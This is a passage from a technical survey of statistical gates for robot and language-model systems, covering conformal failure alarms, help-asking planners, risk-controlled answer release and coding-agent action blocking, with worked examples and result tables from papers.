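They rank these deviations and take the conformal threshold *h* as before, with *n* now the size of the second group. The limit at step *t* is $\mu_t + h s_t$. A new run crosses this limit at some step only if its largest deviation exceeds *h*, so the chance of a false alarm is at most *a* for the whole run, however many steps it has.

Suppose the mean is 1 and the scale 0.5 during the approach, and the mean is 4 and the scale 1 during the grasp. With *h* = 2, the limit is 2 during the approach and 6 during the grasp. A score of 3 during the approach therefore sets off the alarm, but it would not with a constant threshold of 6.

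Xu and colleagues tested the band on STAC, an earlier score that measures how much a robot's successive plans disagree. On the nut task, successful runs took 151 steps on average. The average alarm came at step 352 with a constant threshold, far too late to be useful, and at step 119 with the band. The band improved a weighted measure of accuracy in five of eight simulated settings but worsened it in the other three.

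A varying limit also assumes that runs are at about the same stage at the same step. If the robot is slow, it may still be approaching the object when the limit for the grasp takes effect. In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) tried indexing the limits by step number, by the share of the run completed and by a few broad stages. The last two depend on the length of the run, which isn't available to a live gate in advance.

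### Unfamiliar observations and uncertain actions

The alarm also needs a score that separates successes from failures. FAIL-Detect's best score comes from a flow-matching network trained on observations from successful demonstrations. Each observation consists of camera features and the robot's posture, and the network learns to turn these observations into standard random noise. At runtime, the network transforms each new observation, and the score is the result's squared distance from the center of the noise. Unfamiliar observations tend to end up far from the center.

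Xu and colleagues tested nine scores on four simulated tasks. They also tested most of the scores on a two-armed Franka robot that folded a towel or set a fallen cup upright and wiped up the spill. The best FAIL-Detect score in each setting had an average balanced accuracy of about 75% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. These averages are somewhat optimistic, since nobody knows in advance which score will do best. On average, the alarms came before a successful run would normally have ended. The flow-matching score took about 0.04 seconds per step on the nut task, compared with 1.45 seconds for STAC, which samples 256 plans at each step.

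No single value of *a* worked best everywhere. With one of the scores, raising *a* from 1% to 20% increased weighted accuracy from 33% to 58% on a task that involved assembling a frame and hanging a tool, but lowered it from 90% to 79% on a two-armed task with a displaced camera. Xu and colleagues recommend choosing *a* based on how bad a false alarm would be. The choice also depends on the base rate of failure and how bad a missed failure would be.

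When conditions changed, alarm limits set from normal runs worked less well on the real robot than in simulation. In simulation, they still worked well when the researchers moved the camera up 10 centimeters partway through a run. On the real robot, they sometimes stopped every run when the towel started out crumpled or the cleaning cloth was green instead of white. The robot still succeeded in 58% of runs with the crumpled towel and 40% with the green cloth.

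Those successes were often slow or jerky, and Xu and colleagues suggest they should perhaps count as failures. That would change the definition of failure after the fact. For an owner who only wants a folded towel, the alarms on those runs are false. Recalibrating in each changed setting helped, but it required 14 to 17 successful runs per setting from a robot that failed about half the time.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, a system that tries to avoid such alarms by requiring two signs of trouble at once. One sign is unfamiliarity, which FIPER measures with *random network distillation*. One network has fixed random weights, and a second is trained on observations from successful runs to reproduce the first one's outputs. The score is the size of the difference between the two outputs, which is usually larger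 on unfamiliar observations.

FIPER's other score measures how uncertain the robot's next actions are. The software samples a batch of possible plans, sorts the predicted hand positions at each future moment into small cells, and computes the entropy

$$-\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c ,$$

where $p_c$ is the share of plans in cell *c*. If half the plans pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, with each half in a single cell, the entropy is only 1 bit. If the plans are spread evenly over 16 cells, it is 4 bits. Variance would be a poor substitute, because two good routes that are far apart have a high variance.

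FIPER adds up each of its two scores over a short window and raises an alarm only when both sums exceed their limits. If each limit alone has a false alarm rate of at most *a*, the combined alarm does too. When either signal is enough to raise an alarm, as in Liu and colleagues' system, the bound is 2*a*, so each limit would need a false alarm rate of at most *a*/2 to keep that bound at *a*.

Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated tasks and two real ones, folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair under a table. They used 50 successful runs for each simulated task and only ten for each real one, and averaged the results over values of *a* from 1% to 10%. The alarm time below is a share of the maximum run length:

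| Type of limit | Failures caught | False alarms | Balanced accuracy | Alarm time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal band | 72% | 16% | 78% | 47% |
| Constant conformal threshold | 59% | 13% | 73% | 45% |
| Separate limit for each step | 91% | 35% | 78% | 30% |

The paper's main results use the limits in the last row, which give the earliest warnings but have no guarantee. These limits stopped 35% of successful runs. When either score alone could trigger an alarm, the same limits caught every failure but also stopped 95% of successful runs.

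Even the two types of limit with a guarantee had false alarm rates above the intended 1 to 10%. Many test runs, including 300 of the 400 in a block-sorting task, took place under altered conditions, so they were not exchangeable with the calibration runs. Römer and colleagues also trained the unfamiliarity score on the calibration runs, which probably made the calibration scores too low. Ten runs are also too few for a finite conformal threshold at any *a* below 9%.

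### Training on failures as well

Gu and colleagues train on failed runs as well as successful ones, but still calibrate on successes. Their detector, SAFE, is a small network that reads a VLA's internal activity and learns from labelled runs to predict whether the task will fail. In one version, the network outputs a number between 0 and 1 at each step, and the score is the running total, so it never falls. A conformal band built from successful runs sets the alarm threshold. Training on failures can improve the score, but the guarantee still covers only false alarms.

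The real-robot test used a Franka arm running the VLA π0-FAST on 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer or putting a lid on a pot, with 30 successes and 30 failures per task. In each trial, the researchers kept three tasks out of training. SAFE's AUROC was 0.87 on the tasks seen in training and 0.64 on the unseen ones. In simulation the drop was much smaller, from 0.81 to 0.78. All real runs of a task had the same length, so the network couldn't use duration to detect failures.

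The guarantee was also weaker on new tasks. When Gu and colleagues calibrated the band on familiar tasks and applied it to new ones, the false alarm rate exceeded *a* on three of five benchmarks.

SAFE often raised its alarm before a human annotator judged that the run had failed. With π0-FAST in simulation, it flagged 40% of failures after the first step. But annotators marked a run as failed only after the robot had been stuck for a few seconds or had missed several grasps, so an alarm could come before the label without predicting anything. An alarm at the first step can reflect only the starting scene, the instruction and the first planned movement, so it may mostly identify difficult tasks.

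Liu and colleagues later compared these methods on ten long simulated tasks. Their own system, ReAP, uses one network to judge failure from the current camera image and another to predict how that judgment will change after the planned movement. The table gives balanced accuracy and the average alarm time as a share of the failed run, with a missed failure counted as 100%:

| Method | OpenVLA | π0 |
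|---|---|---|
| FAIL-Detect's flow-matching score | 53.1%, 81% | 86.2%, 45% |
| FIPER | 80.8%, 81% | 86.6%, 52% |
| SAFE, summed version | 68.7%, 64% | 86.9%, 38% |
| ReAP | 77.0%, 33% | 86.5%, 40% |

On π0, the four methods are almost equally accurate. On OpenVLA, FIPER is the most accurate, but its alarms come so late that there may be little time left to intervene. ReAP is about four points less accurate but warns much earlier, so it is probably the better choice if a human needs time to take over.

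### Altered scenes and instructions

*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) aims to make SAFE more reliable when conditions change. The researchers add distracting objects or clutter to a scene, reword the instruction, or do both, then run the robot again and record the new outcome. They add these altered runs to both the training data and the calibration set. A threshold from the enlarged set is valid for new successes from the same mixture of conditions, but the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't restore the guarantee under arbitrary changes.

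They report a "ROC-AUC" that differs from the AUROC used so far. They set *a* to values from 10% to 90%, plot the detection rate against the false alarm rate at each value, and measure the area under only that part of the curve. If the false alarm rate ranges from 10% to 60%, the area can't exceed 0.5, even for a gate that catches every failure. A gate that always raises an alarm has the same two rates at every value of *a*, so its curve is a single point with an area of zero, while its ordinary AUROC would be 0.5. A value of 0.38 therefore doesn't mean that a score ranks runs worse than chance.

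The researchers also report *F1*, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught:

| Setting | Always alarm, F1 | SAFE, F1 | SAFECAST, F1 | SAFE, area | SAFECAST, area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot, π0 | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Real robot, π0-FAST | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Simulation, π0 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
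| Simulation, OpenVLA | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.80 |

SAFECAST improves on SAFE in every row, but on the real robot with π0, a constant alarm has a higher F1 (0.73) than either method. F1 ignores successful runs that correctly trigger no alarm, so a constant alarm scores well when failures are common. If a share *f* of runs fail, its F1 is 2*f*/(1 + *f*), so 0.73 implies that about 58% of these runs failed. A constant alarm is useless as a gate because the robot would never finish a task, but SAFECAST's F1 of 0.54 is not evidence that its own alarms are useful.

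The averages also include levels that few people would use, such as *a* = 90%, which allows the gate to stop nine out of ten successful runs. At *a* = 10%, the F1 with π0 was 0.17 for SAFE and 0.30 for SAFECAST. Unless their alarms were less accurate than random ones, SAFE caught only about a tenth of the failures and SAFECAST about a fifth. Even at *a* = 90%, SAFECAST's F1 was 0.67, below that of the constant alarm.

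Altered runs are hard to collect on a real robot, but simulation can replace some of them. With π0, a network trained in simulation and calibrated on altered real runs had an F1 of 0.52, compared with 0.48 for one trained and calibrated only on real runs. Using every kind of alteration that Rajaprakash and colleagues tried generally gave worse results than using only distracting objects and reworded instructions.

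To limit missed failures as well, engineers have to calibrate on failed runs, using the ranking argument in reverse. If they take the maximum score from each of 19 failed runs and set the alarm threshold at the lowest of these, the chance of missing a new failure exchangeable with those runs is at most 5%. But if this threshold is lower than the one required for the successful runs, no single threshold meets both targets.

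In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) test many thresholds and accept only those that satisfy both limits with high probability. They count a failure as caught only if the alarm comes no later than the point where an annotator judged the run to have gone wrong. Whenever the procedure accepted a threshold, both limits held on familiar tasks. On new tasks, the false alarm limit held in 40 to 86% of such cases, depending on the setting, compared with at most 21% for the alternatives. The method requires labelled failures and failure times, and they annotated 3,180 runs. They also propose a bound on the probability of failure after an alarm, but that probability still depends on how often the robot fails in use.

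## Robot planners and question answering: gates with a bounded error rate

For the robot alarms, engineers chose a tolerated false alarm rate and found the threshold by ranking past runs. Ranking can also bound the rate of errors that a gate lets through. The designer chooses a tolerated error rate, such as 15%, and sets the gate to meet it without estimating a failure probability for any single case.

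### Robots that ask for help

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes such a gate, called KnowNo, for robots that get their plans from a language model. KnowNo handles ambiguous instructions such as "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. The language model writes four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which step is right, and its probabilities for the letters A to E serve as scores. The method scores single letters because the probability of a whole sentence depends heavily on its length.

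Suppose people have labelled the right option in 19 past scenarios, and the designer tolerates errors in 15% of new ones. The software looks up the probability that the model gave the right option in each scenario, and the three lowest are 0.08, 0.15 and 0.22. The conformal threshold is 0.22, because a new scenario has a 3 in 20 chance of ranking among the lowest three of all 20. From then on, the software keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.22. These options form the *prediction set*, which leaves out the right option in at most 15% of scenarios. (Papers on conformal prediction call the share of sets that contain the right answer "coverage", which is unrelated to the share of cases that a gate lets through.)

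The robot acts alone only if exactly one option remains. The plastic bowl is the right choice in all three of these cases:

| Plastic bowl | Metal bowl | Other options | Prediction set | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 | Plastic | Acts correctly |
| 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.15 | Plastic, metal | Asks |
| 0.12 | 0.81 | 0.07 | Metal | Acts wrongly |

If the right option is the only one in the set, the robot takes it, and if there are others, a human who answers correctly picks the right one. The plan can therefore fail only when the set leaves out the right option, so the 15% bound on incomplete sets also bounds failed plans. Some of these failures are harmless, because a human who doesn't see the right option stops the robot.

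As with the robot alarms, the steps of a longer task are not exchangeable, so Ren and colleagues score each whole sequence by the lowest probability the model gave to a right option. If the right options had probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.8, the sequence's score is 0.3. The robot then applies the threshold calibrated from these scores at every step. Every step's set contains the right option exactly when the lowest of the right options' probabilities reaches the threshold, so the bound covers the whole task. Ren and colleagues build the calibration sequences assuming that every earlier step was correct, which also holds in a live run until a set first omits the right option.

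Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo with Google's PaLM 2 model on two real robots. One sorted toy food according to a person's partly stated preferences, and the other moved objects around an office kitchen. They compared KnowNo with Simple Set, which adds options in order of probability until their total probability passes a cut-off. They tuned the cut-off to match KnowNo's rate of correct plans in simulation.

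| Task and method | Target | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Tasks with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Sorting, Simple Set | | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| Sorting, no help | | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen, Simple Set | | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen, no help | | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo met its target for correct plans in both settings, but in the kitchen it completed only 76% of tasks because the robot sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan. The guarantee assumes that execution succeeds and that the human answers correctly. If the human gave a wrong answer 5% of the time, the kitchen robot's failure rate could rise by about three percentage points.

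The guarantee holds even with a poor model, but the robot then asks for help more often. With GPT-3.5, which favored options D and E regardless of their content, the planner still chose correctly in 87% of kitchen scenarios, but it asked for help in 86% of them, compared with 67% for PaLM 2. A robot that always asked for help would satisfy any error limit, so the help rate matters as much as the success rate.

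The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of robots. Five robots with ten possible actions each have 100,000 joint actions. *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (Wang, He and Kantaros, 2024) has the robots choose in turn, each with its own prediction set, so the user can also see which robot needs help. The bound covers the whole team's plan but again assumes error-free execution.

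### When the robot can't do what the user wants

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops the assumption that the robot can carry out any plan. The system samples ten possible movements from the robot's policy and uses a learned simulator to predict the camera's view after each one. A vision-language model describes the predicted outcomes in words. A second model then assigns probabilities to the different descriptions and to "none of the above", and a conformal threshold turns these probabilities into a prediction set.

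If the set contains one movement, the robot executes it. If it contains several options, the robot asks the user what they meant. If it contains only "none of the above", a human takes control, and the system uses the correction to train a small additional network that adjusts the policy's movements. The set has to contain every acceptable option, rather than at least one as in KnowNo, so that the robot asks about the user's preference instead of guessing it.

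The researchers calibrated with 80 pairs of starting scenes and instructions, half of them ambiguous, and set a target of 85%. They then ran 20 trials with clear instructions and 20 with ambiguous ones for each task. The table gives the share of completed tasks:

| Task and instruction | Policy alone | Uncalibrated choice | Calibrated, with questions | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup into bin, clear | 35% | 80% | 85% | 90% |
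| Cup into bin, ambiguous | 35% | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Block into hole, clear | 30% | 65% | 70% | 75% |
| Block into hole, ambiguous | 30% | 40% | 55% | 70% |
| Simulated nut on peg, clear | 45% | 65% | 60% | 70% |
| Simulated nut on peg, ambiguous | 25% | 25% | 55% | 65% |

Calibration helped most with ambiguous instructions, where the uncalibrated model tended to pick one interpretation with high confidence. After retraining, the robot completed 85% of the cup tasks overall, but only 72.5% of the block tasks and 67.5% of the nut tasks. Yuan and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the simulator, which models precise contact between objects poorly. The guarantee depends on the predicted outcomes and their descriptions being right. It also covers the choice between acting, asking and handing over, but a justified handover appears as a failure in the table. With only 40 trials, a result of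 85% is compatible with a true rate from about 70% to 94%.

The system needed less human effort than the two alternatives. In the cup task, humans intervened in 6% of steps, counting each question as one step. The rate was 10% when a human watched and stepped in at will, and 16% when disagreement within an ensemble triggered the handover.

### Choosing a threshold for answered questions

A gate for question answering often has no set of options to offer. It either releases the language model's answer or withholds it, and the designer wants at most 5% of the released answers to be wrong. Suppose the engineers fix one threshold in advance, run the gate on labelled questions and find no errors in 59 accepted answers. The binomial bound used for the image classifiers then supports the 5% limit at 95% confidence. With one error they would need 93 accepted answers, and with two errors 124. If the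 gate accepts 40% of questions, it needs about 148 labelled questions to yield 59 accepted answers.

Engineers rarely know a good threshold in advance, so they test several and keep the passing one that releases the most answers. Testing several weakens the evidence that the chosen threshold meets the error limit. If ten thresholds all have true error rates just above 5%, each has nearly a 5% chance of passing the test by luck. If the tests were independent, the chance that at least one passes would be about 40%. In practice, the thresholds release mostly the same answers, so the chance is lower, but it is still above 5%.

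*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats choosing a threshold as testing many hypotheses. The hypothesis for each threshold is that its error rate is above the limit, and the *p-value* is the largest chance of seeing so few errors if that were true. The simplest correction for testing many thresholds, the Bonferroni correction, divides the allowed 5% by the number of thresholds. With ten thresholds, each has to pass at 0.5%, which takes 104 accepted answers without an error instead of 59.

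*Fixed sequence testing* avoids this cost when the engineers can guess which thresholds are safest. Before looking at the calibration data, they put the thresholds in order, usually from strictest to most permissive. They test each at the full 5% and stop at the first that doesn't pass. To accept any unsafe threshold, the procedure would have to accept the first unsafe one in the order, and the chance of that is at most 5%. In this invented example, the limit on the accepted error rate is 5%:

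| Minimum confidence | Accepted answers | Errors | Observed error rate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 62 | 0 | 0% | 4.2% |
| 0.8 | 100 | 1 | 1.0% | 3.7% |
| 0.7 | 140 | 3 | 2.1% | 7.7% |

The procedure accepts 0.9 and 0.8 and stops at 0.7, so the gate can use 0.8. The Bonferroni correction would have required a p-value below 1.7% and rejected all three thresholds. If the procedure started at a threshold of 0.99 that accepts only 30 answers, it would stop there with no usable threshold, because 30 answers are too few to pass the test even if all of them are correct. *Learn then Test* therefore also allows several starting points, with the 5% divided among them.

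### Controlling the average error

*Conformal risk control*, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, introduced, needs less data but gives a weaker guarantee. Every case has a loss $L_i(\lambda)$ between 0 and a maximum *B*, where $\lambda$ measures how strict the gate is. The engineer picks the least strict gate for which

$$\frac{L_1(\lambda)+\dots+L_n(\lambda)+B}{n+1} \le a .$$

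The extra *B* accounts for the worst possible loss on the next case. If the engineer knew that case's real loss, a gate at least as permissive would keep the average over all *n* + 1 cases at or below *a*. Because the cases are exchangeable, each is equally likely to be the next one, so the next case's expected loss is at most *a*. When the loss is 1 if a prediction set omits the right answer and 0 otherwise, the formula gives the ordinary conformal threshold.

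The proof requires that a stricter gate never increases the loss on any case. For question answering, an engineer can count a loss of 1 when the gate releases a wrong answer and 0 when it releases a right answer or none. Making the gate stricter can then only reduce a loss from 1 to 0 or leave it unchanged. With 199 labelled questions and a limit of 5%, the gate may release at most nine wrong answers to those questions, since (9 + 1)/200 = 0.05.

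The error rate among released answers doesn't have this property. A stricter threshold might raise the rate by withholding ten right answers and no wrong ones. Without the property, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to the maximum. One remedy is to replace each case's loss with its worst value at any stricter setting, but this can make the gate very cautious.

*A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) refines the method by recovering some of the error budget that the formula leaves unused. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) extends the guarantee from the average loss to the average of the worst losses, which is more relevant when rare errors are severe.

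### Three promises behind a 5% limit

A 5% limit can apply to different error rates. Suppose a gate receives 1,000 questions, answers 400 of them and gets 40 wrong. Its error rate is 4% over all questions but 10% over the questions it answers, so it meets a 5% limit only on the first rate. A user who sees only the answers cares about the second rate.

KnowNo's guarantee limits the error rate across all scenarios, including those where the robot asks for help. In the kitchen scenarios, the robot acted alone 33% of the time. If all the errors allowed by the 15% limit occurred when it acted alone, about 45% of its independent actions would be wrong, and the guarantee would still hold.

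The third promise concerns the average error over the calibration sets that engineers might have collected. The bound in conformal risk control applies to this average, as does the limit on a robot's false alarms, so the error of the one gate engineers actually use may exceed the bound.

In one test, *Conformal Risk Control* set a 10% limit on the average share of polyp pixels that a model missed in images of the gut. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, with 1,000 calibration images each, the miss rate averaged 9.9% with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. If the results were roughly normally distributed, about 45% of the splits exceeded the limit, although some of the variation comes from the limited number of test images.

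*Learn then Test* gives a stronger guarantee that the selected gate satisfies the limit with a stated probability, such as 95%. Ren and colleagues get the same kind of guarantee by tightening KnowNo's threshold. With 400 calibration scenarios, they have to calibrate for an error rate of about 11% to be 99% confident that the actual rate is below 15%, so the robot asks for help more often.

### Changing the model after calibration

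All these guarantees assume that the calibration cases resemble new ones. Updating the model breaks this assumption, because the calibration records show how an earlier version behaved. If the new version also learns from cases that the gate let through, the records depend on the gate's past decisions.

*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) adapts conformal risk control to this setting by adjusting how often the system takes each action. It controls only the average risk. Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, proposed a version that aims to keep each round's risk below the limit with high probability. They estimate the risk of a candidate gate as

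$$\hat{R} = w_1L_1+\dots+w_nL_n+w_{n+1}B ,$$

where the weights sum to 1. With equal weights, this is the formula for conformal risk control. After an update, a past action gets more weight if the candidate is more likely to take it than the versions that produced the records. The exact weights require a sum over every possible order of the records, so the researchers approximate them by repeatedly rescaling a table of action probabilities until every row and column sums to 1.

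The method then adds a safety margin to account for having tried many gates. In each of 2,000 simulations, the software multiplies each record's contribution to the estimation error by a random number and finds the largest total error among the candidate gates. For 80% confidence, the margin is the 80th percentile of these largest errors. The system may use any candidate whose estimated risk plus the margin is below the limit. If there is none, it falls back on a policy known to be safe. This approach is less conservative than the Bonferroni correction because it accounts for neighboring thresholds making similar errors. But the guarantee holds only in the limit as the number of records grows.

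The researchers tested the method on SafetyBench, a set of 11,435 multiple-choice questions about safety. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, and saved 11 versions along the way, including the original. For each version they trained a separate gate, a logistic regression on 47 features such as the model's confidence, a summary of its internal activity and the length of the text. Each gate could use any of 41 thresholds. The goal was an error rate of at most 10% among answered questions, with 80% confidence. Calibration started with 512 labelled answers from the original model, and each later version added 129 more.

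Over 200 repetitions, the method kept the error rate below 10% for every version, and at least 80% of the selected gates met the limit. *Learn then Test* with a Bonferroni correction, which ignores the changes in the model, also succeeded when it started with 512 or 1,024 answers. But when it started with 4,096, it exceeded the limit for later versions because too much of its data described the original model, which was no longer in use. At the end, about three quarters of its records still came from that model, compared with fewer than a third when it started with 512.

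In the main SafetyBench test, Guo and colleagues' method had a lower risk than the methods they compared it with, but at the expense of giving fewer correct answers. A gate that refused every question would have met the limit. The test also replayed a fixed series of models, so the answers the gate released had no effect on later versions. The researchers tested real feedback on smaller problems, diagnosing breast cancer and choosing among six stocks, and report that the method met its limits there too. They checked each round separately, but the payments assistant will need a guarantee over many gated steps, which is harder to get.

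### Groups with different error rates

Even when a limit on the error rate of accepted answers holds with high confidence, it applies to the average over users and topics. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) defines risk as the expected loss on a randomly drawn test case, so a small group has little influence on it. Suppose a gate releases 900 answers in English, of which 2% are wrong, and 100 in Welsh, of which 32% are wrong. That makes 18 + 32 = 50 errors in 1,000 answers, so the gate meets a 5% limit even though almost a third of its Welsh answers are wrong.

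Calibrating a separate threshold for each group solves this but multiplies the data required. To support a 5% error limit at 95% confidence, each group needs 59 accepted answers without an error. If only one accepted answer in ten is in Welsh, the engineers have to check about 590 answers or deliberately collect Welsh questions. For a group that makes up 1% of accepted answers, random sampling would take about 5,900. If the 95% confidence has to hold for ten groups at once, each needs 104 error-free answers. Combining ten languages with 20 topics creates 200 groups, which require 11,800 answers even at 59 each.

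Ren and colleagues used this approach in their simulations, with separate calibration data for instructions that were ambiguous about an object's name, a number or a position. Labelling a calibration set of 400 scenarios took about an hour and a half for tasks with one step and four hours for tasks with several, so ten groups with sets of that size would take about 15 to 40 hours. The gate also has to identify the group before it acts, which is easy for a language but harder for a category such as "ambiguous instruction". Where the model performs poorly, a separate threshold may meet the error limit only by withholding almost every answer, so the Welsh speakers would get fewer wrong answers but also very few right ones.

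## Coding agents: blocking an action before it runs

A coding agent is a language model that works on software in steps, often dozens of them. In each step it writes its reasoning in ordinary text and then an action, such as editing a file or running a test. A program carries out the action and returns the result to the agent. A gate can try to predict whether the next action will fail or whether the whole task will, and the two predictions can differ.

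Asking coding agents to estimate their own chance of success doesn't work well. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), GPT-5.2 Codex solved 35% of its tasks, Gemini 3 Pro 22% and Claude Opus 4.5 27%, and all three overestimated their success. In one example, the agent's estimate was 72% before it had written any code and 78% partway through.

### Predicting success from a complete run

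*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) presents Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), a method that turns the probabilities an agent gave to its own tokens over a whole run into 48 numerical features. Nineteen describe how confidence changes during the run, 14 describe the first and last steps, 10 measure how steady the confidence is, and 5 describe the length of the run and its steps.

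Suppose the average token probability in four successive steps is 0.95, 0.93, 0.70 and 0.96. The mean of these is 0.885, the same as for a run that stays at 0.885 throughout. But the largest drop between steps, which is one of the features, is 0.23 in the first run and zero in the second.

A logistic model then combines the features $x_1, \dots, x_{48}$ into a success confidence,

$$\hat{c} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_1x_1+\dots+w_{48}x_{48}+b)}} ,$$

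which is Platt scaling with 48 inputs instead of one. The researchers fit the weights to runs with known outcomes. One version of the method adds a penalty that sets many weights to exactly zero, leaving between 5 and 23 features on average, depending on the benchmark. They chose such a small model because labelled runs are expensive. With 100 to 400 runs, it had lower and steadier errors than neural networks trained on the same task.

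They tested HTC on eight benchmarks with agents that act by writing Python code, although none of the benchmarks is about repairing software. Another language model judged whether the final answers were right, and it agreed with human experts in 90 to 95% of the cases they checked. These are the results for the version with fewer features:

| Benchmark | Tasks | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
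| SimpleQA (facts) | 500 | 0.068 | 0.140 | 0.752 |
| HotpotQA (facts from several documents) | 500 | 0.082 | 0.182 | 0.729 |
| StrategyQA (implicit reasoning) | 500 | 0.055 | 0.136 | 0.665 |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 500 | 0.048 | 0.070 | 0.816 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 448 | 0.102 | 0.213 | 0.706 |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 500 | 0.059 | 0.117 | 0.749 |
| HLE (very hard expert questions) | 500 | 0.031 | 0.090 | 0.644 |
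| GAIA (web and tool use) | 165 | 0.142 | 0.233 | 0.686 |

The improvement in ECE looks largest on HLE, where temperature scaling of the last step's confidence left an ECE of 0.436. Before scaling, the ECE was 0.686 and the Brier score 0.561. The agents probably solved about 10% of the tasks, since 0.561 − 0.686² is about 0.09, or 0.1 × 0.9. Temperature scaling can only move a success confidence towards 50%, so it can't reach 10%, but HTC can by adjusting *b*. However, a constant forecast of 10% would also have a Brier score of about 0.09, so HTC's forecasts on HLE are hardly more useful than the constant.

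When the researchers pooled seven benchmarks, the AUROC was 0.843, higher than on any single benchmark. The five length features alone reached 0.783. Some of this ranking quality probably comes from telling easy benchmarks from hard ones, which doesn't help a gate that handles one kind of task.

Calibration and ranking also transferred differently between benchmarks. A model fitted to SimpleQA worked slightly better on HotpotQA than one fitted to HotpotQA. A model fitted to MMLU-Pro ranked HLE runs as well as one fitted to HLE (AUROC 0.645 against 0.644), but its ECE was 0.504, compared with 0.031 for the model fitted to HLE. MMLU-Pro is much easier than HLE, so the model fitted to it predicted far too many successes.

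Zhang and colleagues fitted one model to the other seven benchmarks and applied it to GAIA without retraining. Its ECE was 0.118, better than the 0.142 of a model fitted to GAIA, but its AUROC was lower (0.647 against 0.686). With 165 tasks and ten bins, a perfectly calibrated model could have an ECE of about 0.1 by chance, so the difference in ECE means little. The transferred model's Brier score was 0.245, only slightly better than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%.

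HTC can't yet block an action, because it needs the complete run. The researchers suggest fitting versions of it to partial runs to give early warnings. HTC also needs the agent's token probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide.

### A small model scores the agent's text

Grotov and Malykh (2026) remove both obstacles in *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* with a method called Speculative Uncertainty. A small open model, Qwen3-4B, processes the text the agent has already written and calculates how predictable each token was. This reverses speculative decoding, a technique for speeding up language models in which a small model proposes tokens and a large one checks them.

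For each token, the software records three numbers. *Surprisal* is the negative logarithm of the probability the small model gave the token. The *gap* is the log-probability of the small model's most likely token minus that of the token the agent wrote. *Entropy* measures how widely the small model spread its probabilities. If the small model gave 60% to its most likely token and 5% to the agent's token, the surprisal is −ln 0.05 = 3.0 and the gap is ln(0.60/0.05) = 2.5.

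The software summarizes each of these three signals with eight statistics, such as the mean, maximum and trend. It computes these separately for the reasoning and the actions in the last three steps, including the action about to run. Adding the lengths of the two parts gives 2 × 3 × 8 + 2 = 50 features for a logistic model.

Before a failing action, entropy tends to be higher than usual in the agent's reasoning but lower than usual in the action itself. Reasoning and actions therefore need separate features, because pooling them partly cancels the signal. A gate that blocked only high-entropy commands would tend to block the wrong ones.

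The failure event is that the next tool call returns an error. Grotov and Malykh trained the small model and the logistic model on 10,000 runs, with 327,098 tool calls, by the agent Qwen3-Coder-480B. They tested the method on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software issues from GitHub, and compared it with other scores:

| Score | Uses the agent's token probabilities at runtime | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
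| Stated confidence | No | 0.57 |
| Average token probability, last part of the text | Yes | 0.68 |
| HTC | Yes | 0.82 |
| Small model without training | No | 0.61 |
| Small model trained on the agent's text, pooled features | No | 0.71 |
| Small model trained on the agent's text, separate features | No | 0.76 |
| Small model trained on the agent's token probabilities | No | 0.77 |

Training the best version of the small model required the agent's token probabilities. The researchers had these because Qwen3-Coder is an open model, though they treated it as closed at runtime. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is closed, they could train only on text. The AUROC was 0.76 after training on Claude's own runs and 0.69 after training on Qwen's.

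### Fewer errors, but fewer solved tasks

The gate compares the predicted chance that the action will run with a threshold chosen on the training data. If the chance is high enough, the software executes the action. Otherwise, it adds a hint that the action may fail and asks the agent for a new plan. After a fixed number of attempts, the software stops and returns a low-confidence warning. Scoring takes about 0.1 seconds per step.

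The researchers ran Qwen3-Coder with and without the gate on SWE-Bench Verified and on DA-Code, a set of data science tasks that they had not used for training:

| | SWE-Bench Verified | DA-Code |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls with errors | 21% → 15% | 14% → 6% |
| Tokens per task | −14% | −19% |
| Solved tasks | 49% → 44% | 64% → 63% |
| Failing actions blocked | 72% | 69% |
| Good actions blocked | 14% | 16% |

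From the last two rows and the error rate without the gate, we can calculate how often a block is correct. On SWE-Bench Verified, 1,000 proposed actions would divide like this:

| | Would fail | Would succeed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
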